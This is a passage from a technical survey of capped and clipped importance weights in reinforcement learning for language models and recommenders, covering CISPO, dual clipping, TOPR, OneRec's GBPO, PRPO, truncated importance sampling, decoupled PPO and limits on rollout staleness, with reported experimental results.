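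Language model training often subtracts a baseline from rewards, which can make them negative. Capping the weight of a negative reward raises the estimate, so a capped estimate is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. PPO's clipped surrogate is still a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate because PPO doesn't cap the weights of outputs with negative advantages.

That lower bound allows large updates on negative samples, such as the factor of −5 in the first table. For a negative advantage, w · A falls in proportion to w. If a rule limits the size of the factor to a constant K, its objective can fall only as fast as K · log w, so it must lie above w · A for large enough ratios. No rule can therefore keep the lower bound for every negative sample and also bound the gradient. Several newer rules give up the lower bound to limit large negative updates.

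### CISPO

The developer MiniMax introduced one such rule in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model. Its researchers found that PPO-style clipping removed certain low-probability tokens early. Their ratios tended to be high after the first update on a batch, so they contributed nothing to the later updates. Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization (CISPO) limits the weight instead of stopping the update. The gradient for each token, as *CorrGRPO* (2026) writes it out, is

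clip(w, 1 − η_low, 1 + η_high) · A · ∇ log π

with the clipped weight treated as a constant. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a version for later models that sets the lower limit to zero. Since a ratio is never negative, only the upper limit remains, and CISPO becomes the constant capped weight from the table, which YouTube's recommender had already used in 2019.

The lower limit matters most for bad outputs. As training makes a bad token less likely, its ratio falls. With a lower limit of zero, the factor shrinks in proportion, to −0.5 when the probability has halved and to −0.01 when it has fallen to a hundredth of its original value. With a lower limit of 0.8, the factor would stay at −0.8 however unlikely the token became. A related method, GPPO, has this property. Zheng and colleagues had to multiply GPPO's negative updates by 0.01 to keep training from collapsing within the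 first epoch. The lower limit may not be the only cause, because GPPO also leaves the factor unbounded for large ratios.

Lambert describes CISPO as accepting some bias in exchange for lower variance, without dropping tokens. CISPO has no built-in limit on the ratio beyond which it stops raising a good token's probability. A token with a positive advantage still gets the maximum weight at a ratio of 5 or 50. Still, according to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a comparison by Khatri and colleagues found that CISPO had the best long-run performance of the language model algorithms developed in the previous year.

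Bounding the weight also does not solve the problem of missing outputs. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) analyses an update whose constant weight must lie between 1/ζ and ζ for some ζ ≥ 1. Its convergence theorem still depends on how often the behaviour policy keeps the correct response above a minimum probability throughout training.

### Dual clipping and TOPR

Dual clipping, which Zheng and colleagues trace to a 2020 paper on multiplayer battle games, keeps PPO's objective for positive advantages and adds a limit for negative ones:

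max( PPO objective, c · A ) for A < 0

Zheng and colleagues use c = 3. At a ratio of 5 and an advantage of −1, the PPO objective is −5 and the limit is −3, so the objective is held constant at −3 and its gradient is zero. The factor therefore jumps from nearly −3 just below a ratio of 3 to 0 just above it. If updates to other tokens have made a bad token five times as likely, its own term does not help lower its probability. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video recommender discussed below, similarly argues that dual clipping is more stable than PPO but discards too many negative samples, which slows learning.

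Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR) uses the whole response's ratio and also treats positive and negative rewards differently. As Lambert describes it, TOPR applies no importance weight to responses with positive rewards and limits the weight of those with negative rewards to between 0 and 1. A response with a positive reward therefore always has a factor of +1 per unit of reward, so TOPR trains on it as if it were a demonstration. A response with a negative reward has a factor between −1 and 0, which moves toward 0 as the policy makes that response less likely.

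These limits bound both kinds of update without stopping either. However, TOPR doesn't correct for how often the behaviour policy produced each good output. On the two-item log, where every reward is zero or positive, TOPR reduces to training without weights and settles at showing B 25% of the time. A recommender trained this way on clicks alone would reproduce the old system's bias towards certain items. Negative rewards, when available, can counteract this by making outputs that the behaviour policy produced too often less likely.

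### Kuaishou's modified ratio

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, trains its OneRec recommender using GRPO with a modified importance ratio. OneRec is a *generative recommender*, which means it writes a video's identifier as a short sequence of tokens, much as a language model writes a word. According to *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), a separate server generates 512 candidate videos for each user in a 1% subset, and a reward model scores them. The trainer sends that server new parameters only every 1,000 steps, so the policy generating the candidates and the policy being trained can diverge between updates.

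The report notes that GRPO allows very large ratios when the advantage is negative, which can make gradients explode. Its modified version, Early Clipped GRPO, replaces the old probability μ in the denominator by

max( μ, π / (1 + ε + δ) )

and treats the result as a constant. The ratio then becomes

π / max(μ, π / (1 + ε + δ)) = min(w, 1 + ε + δ)

The change is a propensity floor like the ones recommender researchers already used, except that it rises and falls with the current policy. Unlike a fixed floor, it gives every item the same cap. The usual GRPO clipping is applied afterward.

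With Kuaishou's δ of 0.1 and an ε of 0.2, the cap is 1.3. A bad video with a ratio of 5 gets a factor of −1.3, compared with −5 under GRPO and 0 under dual clipping. The cap doesn't affect good videos, because GRPO already stops their gradient once the ratio passes 1.2. At ratios above 1.3, OneRec therefore stops the gradient for positive advantages, as PPO does, and applies a constant weight to negative ones.

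In online tests, reinforcement learning with the full reward model raised time spent in Kuaishou's main app by 0.26% and in Kuaishou Lite by 0.22%, compared with the same system without reinforcement learning. The report's other online tests varied the number of candidates, the search method, the reference model and the reward, but not the ratio rule, so they do not show how much the cap helped.

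Negative advantages still caused harm when the factor was bounded. After reinforcement learning, fewer than half of the identifiers the model generated belonged to real videos. The report attributes this to negative advantages, which shifted probability towards the token that was already most likely and left some valid tokens about as unlikely as invalid ones. Rewarding a random selection of valid identifiers raised the valid share to 95%.

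### When the ratio is always 1

OneRec-V2 also learns from how users responded to the videos they saw. A video gets an advantage of +1 if its watch time is in the top quarter of the user's history for videos of similar length, −1 if the user explicitly disliked it, and 0 otherwise. Many of the videos came from Kuaishou's older recommendation pipeline, whose probabilities the team could not obtain. YouTube estimated its old probabilities, but Kuaishou sets them equal to the current ones, so the ratio is always 1 and no importance correction takes place.

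No limit on the ratio can affect these samples, but they can still destabilise training. With a ratio of 1, a dislike has a factor of −1 whether the video's token has a probability of 0.5 or 0.001. The derivative of the loss with respect to the token's *logit*, the raw score that the network turns into a probability, has the size of the factor times 1 − π. This is close to its maximum when the token is already very unlikely, so training pushes the model hardest away from tokens it has almost stopped producing.

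Gradient-Bounded Policy Optimization (GBPO), the rule in OneRec-V2, removes clipping and changes the denominator according to the sign:

max(μ, π) for A ≥ 0

max(μ, 1 − π) for A < 0

The denominator is again a constant during differentiation. For good outputs, the factor is min(w, 1) · A. For bad outputs, it is the smaller of w and π/(1 − π), times A. A token in a bad output with a probability of 0.01 therefore has a factor of about −0.01 instead of −1. This behaviour comes from binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no predictions, whose gradient shrinks as the prediction becomes correct.

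The table extends the earlier comparison to these rules. It uses ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1 for OneRec and c = 3 for dual clipping. For GBPO, the output's current probability is 0.1. TOPR uses the ratio of the whole response.

| Ratio | Advantage | Dual clipping | TOPR | OneRec | OneRec-V2 (GBPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1 | +0.5 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 1.5 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 5 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
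| 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.11 |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1.3 | −0.11 |
| 5 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1.3 | −0.11 |

Kuaishou compared training on the older pipeline's samples alone with training on a mixture that included OneRec's own samples, whose probabilities OneRec had recorded. The total number of samples was about the same. Relative to the first OneRec, the number of videos viewed fell by 0.9% and comments fell by 5.0% with the older pipeline's data, while they rose by 0.7% and 6.4% with the mixture. Time spent in the app rose by 0.17% with the older pipeline's data and by 0.23% with the mixture. The mixture had two advantages, known propensities and feedback on the model's own choices, and the test did not separate their effects.

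Zheng and colleagues, some of whom work at Kuaishou, tested GBPO against GRPO, dual clipping and three other variants on public data. A separate model scored 32 candidate products or games for each user, and the top five counted as good. They recorded a collapse when the *hit rate*, the share of users whose next choice was among the model's top ten, fell more than 0.02 below its best validation value.

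With a model that writes identifiers token by token, all 60 runs of the five rival methods collapsed, and none of the 12 GBPO runs did. With a model that picks an item in one step, 28 of 45 rival runs collapsed, and again no GBPO run did. On one dataset, the collapses coincided with spikes in the size of negative updates relative to positive ones, which supports the diagnosis that unbounded factors on bad samples cause collapse. However, dual clipping bounds those factors, and all 12 of its runs with the token-by-token model still collapsed, so large ratios on bad samples cannot be the whole explanation.

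The evidence that GBPO improves accuracy is weaker. The scores come from the best checkpoint before any collapse. With the token-by-token model, GBPO was significantly better in 28 of 60 comparisons on the three Amazon datasets, but there were no significant differences on the games dataset. With the one-step model, dual clipping had the highest average hit rate on all three datasets, although seven of its nine runs produced invalid numbers in the loss. GBPO's main advantage in these tests is that a team can keep training without watching for when to stop.

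Other generative recommenders keep the original clipping rule. *MiniOneRec* (2025), an open-source framework, uses it in GRPO with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) also turns the GRPO term on or off for each training example in an online shop's recommender. The term is on only if the policy ranks the correct item too low and the reward model ranks that item near the top and irrelevant items at the bottom. Otherwise the model learns from the correct item alone. Like zero capping, this drops whole samples from the GRPO term, but based on whether the reward seems reliable rather than on the size of the weight.

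### Proximal ranking policy optimization

PPO's clipping is also used in learning from click logs, in a form that keeps the original four cases. In *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2024) wanted to train a search engine's ranking on logged clicks without making it worse than the production system. Gupta's thesis, *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025), treats this problem and the fine-tuning of generative models as contextual bandit problems.

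Plain PPO fails here because the action is a whole ranking. There are 30,240 ordered ways to show five documents out of ten. If the old policy spreads its choices evenly over them, each ranking has a probability of about 0.000033, and raising it to 0.00004 takes the ratio past 1.2. Swapping two neighbouring documents gives a different action with its own tiny probability, even though users see almost the same page.

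*Proximal ranking policy optimization* (PRPO) replaces the ratio of ranking probabilities with a ratio of exposures. A document's exposure, ω, is the average weight of the positions in which a policy places it. One common choice of weight is 1 / log₂(rank + 1), which is 1 for first place and 0.36 for sixth. Moving a document from sixth place to first then gives an exposure ratio of only 2.8. If ω₀ is the exposure under the old policy and r is the document's estimated relevance, PRPO maximises the sum over documents of

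min(ω/ω₀, ε₊) · r for r ≥ 0

max(ω/ω₀, ε₋) · r for r < 0

This is the simplified PPO objective given earlier, with exposure in place of probability. If the upper limit is 1.15, moving a relevant document from sixth place to fifth raises its ratio to 1.09. Moving it to fourth raises the ratio to 1.21, but this counts as 1.15, so moving it any higher adds nothing more to the objective.

Unlike a click, r can be negative. Gupta and colleagues start with a model's prediction of relevance and correct it using the logged clicks, divided by their propensities, so r can fall below zero when users click less than the model predicted. During training, they set a floor of 10/√N on the propensities in this division, where N is the number of logged interactions. PRPO therefore uses both the floor, to limit the variance of the relevance estimates, and clipping, to limit how far the new ranking moves from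 the old one.

The clipping range widens as data accumulate. Its limits are δ and 1/δ, and the main experiments use δ = 100/N:

| Logged interactions | Clipping range for the exposure ratio |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 to 1 |
| 200 | 0.5 to 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 to 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 to 100 |

At 100 interactions, the objective does not reward changing the old ranking. At 10,000, the upper limit equals Criteo's cap of 100, far above what most exposure ratios can reach, so the clipping has almost no effect. PPO can keep its range fixed because each new batch resets the old policy. PRPO learns from a single log and always compares against the same old policy, so a fixed range would permanently limit what it can learn.

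Gupta and colleagues tested PRPO with simulated clicks on three public search datasets. A ranker trained on 3% of the queries served as the production system. With fewer than 100,000 interactions, using the same relevance estimates without protection led to rankings much worse than the production system's. PRPO matched the production system within about 500 queries and, with enough data, did as well as the unprotected method. A second safe method did the same. It subtracts a penalty based on a bound on the estimate's variance. The penalty grows with the second moment of the exposure ratio and shrinks as the log gets longer.

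When the simulated users became adversarial, they clicked most on the documents that the assumed behaviour model predicted they would click least. With fixed clipping ranges, PRPO's worst losses relative to the production system were about 12%, 10% and 20% on the three datasets. With the narrowest range, 1 to 1, it never fell below the production system after about 400 queries. The variance-based method's performance, by contrast, collapsed as the log grew, because its penalty shrank while the clicks remained misleading.

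Gupta and colleagues describe PRPO's safety as unconditional, and they prove that some clipping range keeps the change in quality below any chosen amount. The proof sets both ends of the range to 1, where the old ranking is the best solution, so it doesn't show how much quality could fall under a wider range. The adversarial results also depend on keeping the range fixed. Under the 100/N schedule from the main experiments, clipping weakens as data grows, as the variance penalty does, and misleading clicks would eventually determine the ranking. A site that wants protection against a wrong model of its users has to keep the range narrow, which also limits improvement.

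## Truncated weights for stale and mismatched rollouts

PPO's formula assumes a single old policy that both generated the batch and is the starting point for the update. Large training systems break this assumption in two ways. *Staleness* occurs when the trainer updates the policy while responses are still being generated or waiting to be used. *Mismatch* occurs when the sampler and trainer compute different probabilities for the same tokens, even with identical parameters. The usual remedy for both is a capped importance weight, like the one recommender systems apply to logged data.

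### Separating staleness from mismatch

In an asynchronous system, one token can have four different probabilities:

| Program | Model weights | Probability of the token |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler | Old | 0.40 |
| Trainer | The same old weights | 0.38 |
| Trainer | Weights at the start of the batch | 0.50 |
| Trainer | Current weights | 0.56 |

The full importance weight is 0.56 / 0.40 = 1.4, and it splits exactly into three ratios:

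(0.38 / 0.40) × (0.50 / 0.38) × (0.56 / 0.50) = 0.95 × 1.32 × 1.12

The mismatch ratio is 0.95, the *staleness ratio* is 1.32, and the update ratio, which PPO normally clips, is 1.12.

Separating mismatch from staleness requires running the trainer once more with the sampler's old weights. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) did this in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They found that mismatch stayed at about 0.02 per token in log-probability throughout training when the sampler used 8-bit numbers. With a 16-bit sampler that never received new weights, mismatch was below 0.001, but the staleness gap grew by two orders of magnitude within 40 steps.

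A small average can hide large errors on single tokens. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in the blog post that proposed TIS for this problem, found that the sampler gave some tokens a probability of 1 while the trainer, with the same weights, gave them a probability of 0. They first tried patching the sampler, a widely used program called vLLM, to report the probabilities it had actually sampled from and to compute its last layer in 32-bit precision. According to a later talk, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the patch helped but did not eliminate the mismatch. The largest mismatches grew with response length and with differences in how the two programs split the model across processors.

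Other errors come from how probabilities and tokens are recorded or passed to the trainer. Some samplers discard unlikely tokens before drawing one but report the probabilities from before the discard. If the trainer receives text instead of token IDs, it may split the text into different tokens than the sampler produced. Li and colleagues point out that the software has to fix these problems before any weighting, because otherwise the trainer divides by the wrong probability or evaluates the wrong token.

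### A wrongly recorded propensity

When a PPO implementation recomputes the old probabilities with the trainer, it does the equivalent of replacing a recommender's recorded propensity with the propensity of a system that did not serve the page.

The two-item example shows what this does to an estimate. The old policy showed item B 10% of the time. If the log wrongly gives 20% for B and 80% for A, the weights for the new policy become 4.5 for B and 0.125 for A, and the IPS estimate is

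(6 × 4.5 + 18 × 0.125) / 100 = 0.29

instead of 0.56. A longer log would not help. In general, if the log contains a propensity μ̂ where the true one was μ, each output counts μ/μ̂ times as much as it should.

In language model training, recomputing the denominator with the trainer makes every ratio exactly 1 at the first gradient step, regardless of the probability the sampler gave each token. If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the trainer gives it 0.05, the correct weight is 0.5. The token gets a weight of 1 instead, so it counts twice as much as it should in the update.

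Li (2025), in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, lists this as a common implementation mistake and stresses that the error is in the assumption about which policy generated the data, not in PPO. The recomputed probability is a sensible reference for limiting the update, but it isn't the propensity.

### Truncated importance sampling

Truncated importance sampling (TIS) corrects the gradient without changing the sampler. In the simplest case, the trainer makes one update per batch and has the same weights as the sampler. Let π be the trainer's probability for a token and μ the sampler's.

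The intended gradient averages over the trainer's own choices, but the sampler wrote the tokens. The ratio π/μ corrects for this at each prefix, as it does for a logged recommendation, and a cap C limits the noise from large ratios:

E_μ[min(π/μ, C) · A · ∇ log π]

This is max capping with the weight held constant. Li's verl documentation gives 1.5 to 5 as the typical range for C when each token has its own weight, and Li and colleagues use 2. Recommender caps of 20 or 100 would almost never take effect here, because most ratios are close to 1. With C = 2, three tokens might fare as follows:

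| Sampler's probability | Trainer's probability | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The cap affects only the second token. The third resembles the contradictory tokens that Yao and colleagues found. Without a weight, it would change the model a lot, because the trainer assigns it such a low probability. The weight nearly removes that effect. In TIS, then, the ratio shrinks the influence of tokens that the sampler produced too often, and the cap limits the influence of those it produced too rarely.

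The weight must be treated as a constant during differentiation. If the loss is written as weight times log-probability and both are differentiated, the gradient of log π is multiplied by w · (1 + log π) · A instead of w · A. For a token with a probability of 0.1, 1 + log π is −1.3, so training would lower the token's probability even when its advantage is positive.

In Yao and colleagues' tests, TIS improved the training of a 32-billion-parameter model with the DAPO recipe, where the largest probability differences reached 1. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model with smaller differences, it did not always help but did no harm. On easy school mathematics, the mismatch hardly mattered even for a 32-billion-parameter model.

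Yao and colleagues also compared TIS with three alternatives in PPO training of a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and only TIS worked consistently. Uncapped weights amplified the noise in the gradient and made training unstable. Recomputing the denominator could make entropy collapse. The third alternative put the sampler's probability directly into PPO's ratio. Yao and colleagues object that PPO may then clip a token before the policy has changed. For example, if mismatch alone gives a token with a positive advantage a ratio of 1.3, that token contributes no gradient even at the first step.

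That objection does not rule out using the sampler's probabilities as the reference. Doing so kept training stable in Qi and colleagues' tests, and Li's verl documentation treats PPO as mathematically correct when the sampler is its only old policy. Whether this approach works well probably depends on how large the mismatch is compared with the clipping range.

### Faster sampling with 8-bit numbers

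Developers can accept more mismatch in exchange for speed once a weight corrects for it. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) report that writing responses took about 70% of the training time in the 32-billion-parameter setting. They released FlashRL, a patch that lets the sampler run a *quantised* copy of the model, with numbers stored in 8 bits, while the trainer keeps its higher precision.

Quantisation without truncated importance sampling (TIS) made sampling faster but training worse. Yao and colleagues report that, with TIS, training on 8-bit rollouts matched training on 16-bit rollouts with TIS and did better than training on 16-bit rollouts without it. Comparing the corrected 8-bit run only with the uncorrected 16-bit run, which many teams would have used as their baseline, would have made quantisation itself look beneficial.

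In *FP8-RL*, Qiu and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 44% more tokens per second, with learning comparable to 16-bit training. They corrected for mismatch by truncating or masking token weights. *QuRL* (2026) uses a quantised sampler with decoupled PPO. *AIS* (2026) argues that no fixed cap stays suitable as the policy becomes more certain, so it adjusts the correction during training.

Correction has limits when the sampler and trainer diverge too far. Anyscale, a company that sells computing infrastructure, switched on 8-bit arithmetic separately in the sampler and the trainer for a four-billion-parameter model. Training became unstable within 70 steps, and the average importance ratio stayed near 0.75, when it should be 1. The sampler may have almost never produced tokens that hold about a quarter of the trainer's probability, which is the same problem of missing support that can occur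 in a recommender's log. Some of the recorded probabilities may also have been wrong.

Several teams therefore reduce the mismatch itself. LMSYS's *Squeezing 1TB Model Rollout into a Single H200* (2026) describes a trainer that imitates 4-bit rounding while the sampler uses actual 4-bit weights, an approach inspired by the developers of the Kimi K2 model. Training was about as stable as 16-bit training, and the trainer and sampler agreed about as closely. In *Towards Blackwell-Native 8-bit and 4-bit RL* (2026), LMSYS compared five low-precision set-ups with 16-bit training on a 30-billion-parameter model, and the reward curves overlapped closely. Li and colleagues list several engineering fixes, including MiniMax's use of 32-bit precision for the model's final layer. Others make the order of arithmetic independent of the batch, or have the trainer reuse the sampler's choices of which parts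 of a *mixture-of-experts* model to activate. Such a model activates only some of its parts for each token, so a tiny numerical difference can send a token through different parts.

### Decoupled PPO

When a batch is stale as well as mismatched, PPO can't use one old policy for both the correction and the limit on the update. It has to compute the correction with the policy that generated the data and limit the update relative to a recent policy.

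*Decoupled PPO*, which Li's verl documentation traces to a 2021 paper by Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, uses a separate policy for each job. Write π₀ for the trainer's policy at the start of the batch, often called the *proximal policy*. For each token, the objective is

(π₀/μ) · min( v · A, clip(v, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ), where v = π/π₀

The first factor, π₀/μ, corrects for sampling the token from μ instead of π₀. It stays constant during the batch, so no gradient flows through it. The update ratio v starts at 1 and measures only how much the token's probability has changed during the current batch. Capping π₀/μ at C gives the PPO form of truncated importance sampling (TIS).

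For the token in the first table, π₀/μ is 0.50 / 0.40 = 1.25 and v is 0.56 / 0.50 = 1.12. Since v is within the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, the gradient's factor with an advantage of +1 is 1.25 × 1.12 = 1.4, the full importance weight. If the token's probability rises above 0.60, v exceeds 1.2 and the gradient becomes zero. In ordinary PPO with the sampler's probability as the denominator, the gradient would be zero before the first update, because the ratio starts at 1.25.

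Hilton and colleagues wanted training to behave the same way whatever the batch size. Pooling data from several workers or from older batches changes the policy that generated the data. If PPO uses a single old policy, this also changes the permitted update. Decoupled PPO can use data from any mixture of policies as long as the software has recorded μ, but it needs an extra pass through the model to compute π₀. The verl library offers a faster mode that skips this pass and uses the sampler's probabilities for both μ and π₀.

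AReaL, an asynchronous training system published in 2025, also separates the correction for the behaviour policy from the limit on the update, and it restricts how old its rollouts can be. *COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested AReaL on two tasks with stale rollouts. On competition mathematics with access to tools, AReaL averaged 48.3%, compared with 43.6% for PPO without a separate correction. On questions that require searching Wikipedia, it averaged 41.8%, compared with 37.4% for PPO. AReaL had the highest average of the existing methods tested on both tasks.

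### LlamaRL and the one-sided cap

Meta's *LlamaRL* (2025) keeps the correction and drops the clipping. Its sampler and trainer run at the same time on separate processors, and the sampler sends each token's probability along with the text. For a response of T tokens, the update is

Σ_t min(π/μ, ρ) · A · ∇ log π

where ρ is a constant between 2 and 10. This is YouTube's capped weight again, applied to tokens instead of videos. The advantage is GRPO's, without the division by the standard deviation.

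LlamaRL drops PPO clipping because clipping comes from trust-region theory, where the old policy is the one just before the update. In LlamaRL, the behaviour policy may be several updates old, run in lower precision and use different sampling settings, so there is little reason to keep the model close to it. The update instead has to correct for the data having come from a different policy, and capping the importance ratio adds some bias to reduce variance, as it does in IPS.

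That argument shows that the sampler is a poor centre for a trust region, but not that training doesn't need one. Decoupled PPO provides a better centre. The experimental evidence against clipping is also weak. The main text reports that the one-sided cap worked better in early tests, but the appendix describes it as equal or slightly better and adds that the two methods could be combined.

The case for using some correction is stronger. On complex mixtures of training data, asynchronous training of models with 8 and 70 billion parameters was sometimes unstable without the weights and stable with them. On mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter model trained asynchronously with the weights did about as well as one trained on fresh data. Asynchronous training was also faster. For a 405-billion-parameter model, the time per step fell from 636 to 60 seconds on the same number of processors,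 though much of that speedup came from running the sampler in 8-bit precision and splitting the model differently in the sampler and the trainer.

### Masking instead of truncating

Some systems drop a token when its ratio is too extreme. Single-rollout Asynchronous Optimization (SAO), as Hu and colleagues describe it, gives each token the weight

w · 1[1 − ε_low ≤ w ≤ 1 + ε_high]

The mask's upper limit works as zero capping does in Bottou and colleagues' Bing estimator, setting any weight above the limit to zero. The lower limit has no counterpart among the recommender estimators, which keep rows with small weights because those rows add little variance. Unlike PPO's clipping, the mask applies regardless of the sign of the advantage.

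The next table compares the rules for an advantage of +1. Token 1 is the token discussed so far. For token 2, the sampler's probability was 0.05. The trainer's probability was 0.25 at the start of the batch and is now 0.27, so the full ratio is 0.27 / 0.05 = 5.4.

| Rule | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with recomputed denominator | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| PPO with the sampler's probability as denominator | 0 | 0 |
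| Decoupled PPO, correction capped at 2 | 1.40 | 2.16 |
| LlamaRL's rule with a cap of 2 | 1.40 | 2 |
| Token mask from 0.5 to 2 | 1.40 | 0 |

The choice between truncation and masking matters more in language model training than it did for Criteo's estimates, because the ratios often lie just above the bound. With a bound of 2, truncation lowers a ratio of 2.5 to 2, which keeps 80% of the weight, while masking sets the weight to zero.

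Li's verl documentation recommends truncation when the data are clean and the mismatch is moderate, because every sample still contributes to training. It recommends masking when samples with large weights are probably garbage. In a recommender, by contrast, a large weight usually marks an item that was rarely shown. When two programs run the same model parameters, a large ratio between their probabilities marks a numerical error. With stale rollouts, a large ratio could also arise because training has since raised the probability of a good token.

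A mask can also apply to a whole response, using the product of its token ratios or some average of them. The verl library offers all of these options, which treat long responses very differently. SWIFT, another training library, records the share of samples affected by truncation or masking, along with the effective sample size, which its documentation expresses as a fraction between 0 and 1. A team can use these metrics to see how much data it loses to its bound.

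Few studies compare masking and truncation directly. In Hu and colleagues' tests, SAO scored 47.9% on mathematics, slightly below AReaL, and 39.8% on search, two points below AReaL. The two methods differ in more than how they treat extreme ratios, so these gaps are weak evidence about the effect of masking.

### Where the truncated weight stops working

In an October 2026 study, Li and colleagues tested which correction suits which gap. They trained small Qwen3 models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Each step used 64 prompts with eight responses per prompt, and each response earned a reward of +1 or −1. They ran every set-up three times, for 40 steps each.

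One sampler ran in 16-bit precision with up-to-date weights, which gives ordinary on-policy training. Another differed only in using 8-bit numbers. The stale sampler ran in 16-bit precision but kept its initial weights for all 40 steps.

To measure the damage, they compared each trained model with one trained on-policy and calculated the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities. Two on-policy runs also differ from each other by chance, so they divided the result by that difference, the *noise floor*. An error of 1 therefore means that a model is no further from on-policy training than another on-policy run would be. For the model with 0.6 billion parameters, the results at step 40 were:

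| Correction | 8-bit sampler: error | 8-bit sampler: accuracy | Stale sampler: error | Stale sampler: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 26.4% | 345 | 0.2% |
| PPO with recomputed denominator | 14.3 | 26.2% | 699 | 0.0% |
| Token weight capped at 2 | 0.74 | 43.2% | 4.5 | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 0.80 | 46.5% | 31.7 | 12.2% |
| Capped weight and score centering | 1.11 | 46.0% | 2.1 | 32.0% |

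On-policy training reached an accuracy of 46.5%, starting from 8.2%.

Marek and Ryabinin's *score centering* subtracts the average gradient of log π over the possible next tokens, taken under the sampler's probabilities. When the data come from the current policy, this average is zero, so an advantage that is the same for every next token has no effect on average. When the sampler's probabilities differ, the average is no longer zero. A positive advantage then pulls the trainer towards the sampler's probabilities, and a negative one pushes it away, regardless of which token was better. An uncapped weight would also remove this effect, but a truncated weight leaves some of it.

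Mismatch is an easier problem than staleness. It stays about the same size, so it distorts each step by a similar amount, and either correction keeps the error at the noise floor. The error from staleness compounds. An imperfect correction biases the update, which moves the trainer further from the sampler, and the larger gap makes the next update more biased.

PPO fails in the table because of the denominator in its importance ratio. The trainer recomputed the old probabilities before each batch, so the ratio left out the gap between the sampler and the policy at the start of the batch. Clipping therefore could not limit that gap, and the error was no smaller than without clipping (534). Marek and Ryabinin had found that PPO could train on stale data. Li and colleagues attribute the difference in results to a different choice of reference policy.

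On the model with 1.7 billion parameters, training with the capped weight collapsed when rollouts were stale. At step 11, the effective sample size of the token ratios fell below half the batch and the error rose above the noise floor. The error grew from 1.4 at step 10 to 24 at step 20 and 152 at step 30. By step 40, accuracy was 0.5%, down from 33.4% before training.

A warning based on a simple formula would have come too late. If the log ratio were normally distributed with mean m, its variance would have to be −2m for the ratios to average 1, and the effective sample size would be a fraction e^(2m) of the batch. That fraction would fall to one half at m = −0.35, a value m reached at step 14. It actually fell to one half at m = −0.15, because a few tokens had much larger ratios than a normal distribution predicts. Teams should therefore compute the effective sample size directly from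 the ratios instead of inferring it from the average KL divergence.

Capped weights do not always lead to this collapse. In a single run on an eight-billion-parameter model with the same stale sampler, the capped weight ended with an error of 6.2 but an accuracy of 51.0%, close to the 55.3% of on-policy training. The stale sampler is also an extreme test, since real systems update the sampler much more often. Truncation is mostly sufficient when staleness is moderate. When Li and colleagues updated the 1.7-billion-parameter model's sampler after every step and allowed responses to lag by at most four versions, the capped weight had an error of 1.4 and an accuracy of 52.9%, compared with 56.8% for on-policy training. Without any weight, accuracy still fell to zero.

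### Limits on staleness

Updating the sampler is an alternative to improving the importance weights. Li and colleagues copy the trainer's parameters to the sampler whenever the effective sample size falls below one half. Their full method, the discrepancy-lag correction, also clips the ratio between the current policy's probabilities and those the trainer computes with the sampler's parameters, and uses a form of score centering to address the mismatch.

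On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, this kept the error at 0.6 and reached an accuracy of 51.9%, against 57.6% for on-policy training. Each run needed only one copy in 40 steps. Adding the same rule to the plain capped weight required two to five copies per run and reduced the error from 115 to 2.6, but one of the three runs still collapsed, and average accuracy was 36.6%. In its current form, the full method took 113 seconds per step, compared with 53 for the capped weight, mostly because of the extra pass at the sampler's weights.

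When Li and colleagues stopped copying the model's weights to the sampler but kept the rest of their method, two of three runs collapsed, although the error measured on the sampler's own text looked normal. The models had moved towards tokens to which the old sampler gave a probability below 0.001. In the models' own responses, these tokens accounted for about 90% of the divergence from the initial model, up from at most 14% before the collapse. Recommender researchers would recognise this as deficient support, which no importance weight can solve. Copying the model's weights to the sampler produces the missing data, as deploying a new policy does for a recommender.

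Systems that send new model weights continuously can apply the limit to individual responses. In another test, the software regenerated any response whose effective sample size fell below one half, using newer model weights. Regenerating these responses, 0.3% of the total, lowered the error from 1.2 to 0.8, but accuracy stayed about the same.

A limit on lag counted in updates depends on how large the updates are. When Li and colleagues plotted their runs against the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, runs at half the learning rate followed the same curve as the original ones. They cite a study by Song and colleagues in which the point where asynchronous GRPO collapsed also depended on that product. A lag of four versions may therefore be harmless in one system and too much in another.

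### Correcting the advantages as well

Every method so far changes a token's weight and takes its advantage as given. Hu and colleagues argue that the advantage is also out of date, because it depends on how the rest of the response turned out, and the old policy wrote the rest. Suppose a token begins a line of reasoning that the old policy usually failed to complete but the current policy usually completes. The advantage estimated from the old responses will be too low, even if the token's weight is correct.

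Their remedy requires a critic. Let V_j be its prediction of the reward still to come before token j, and r_j any reward for that token. In the simplest version, the change in outlook that the token brings is

δ_j = r_j + V_{j+1} − V_j

PPO can estimate a token's advantage by adding up these changes from that token to the end of the response. Coupled Off-Policy Correction (COPC) multiplies the later changes by their token ratios, limited to a range around 1:

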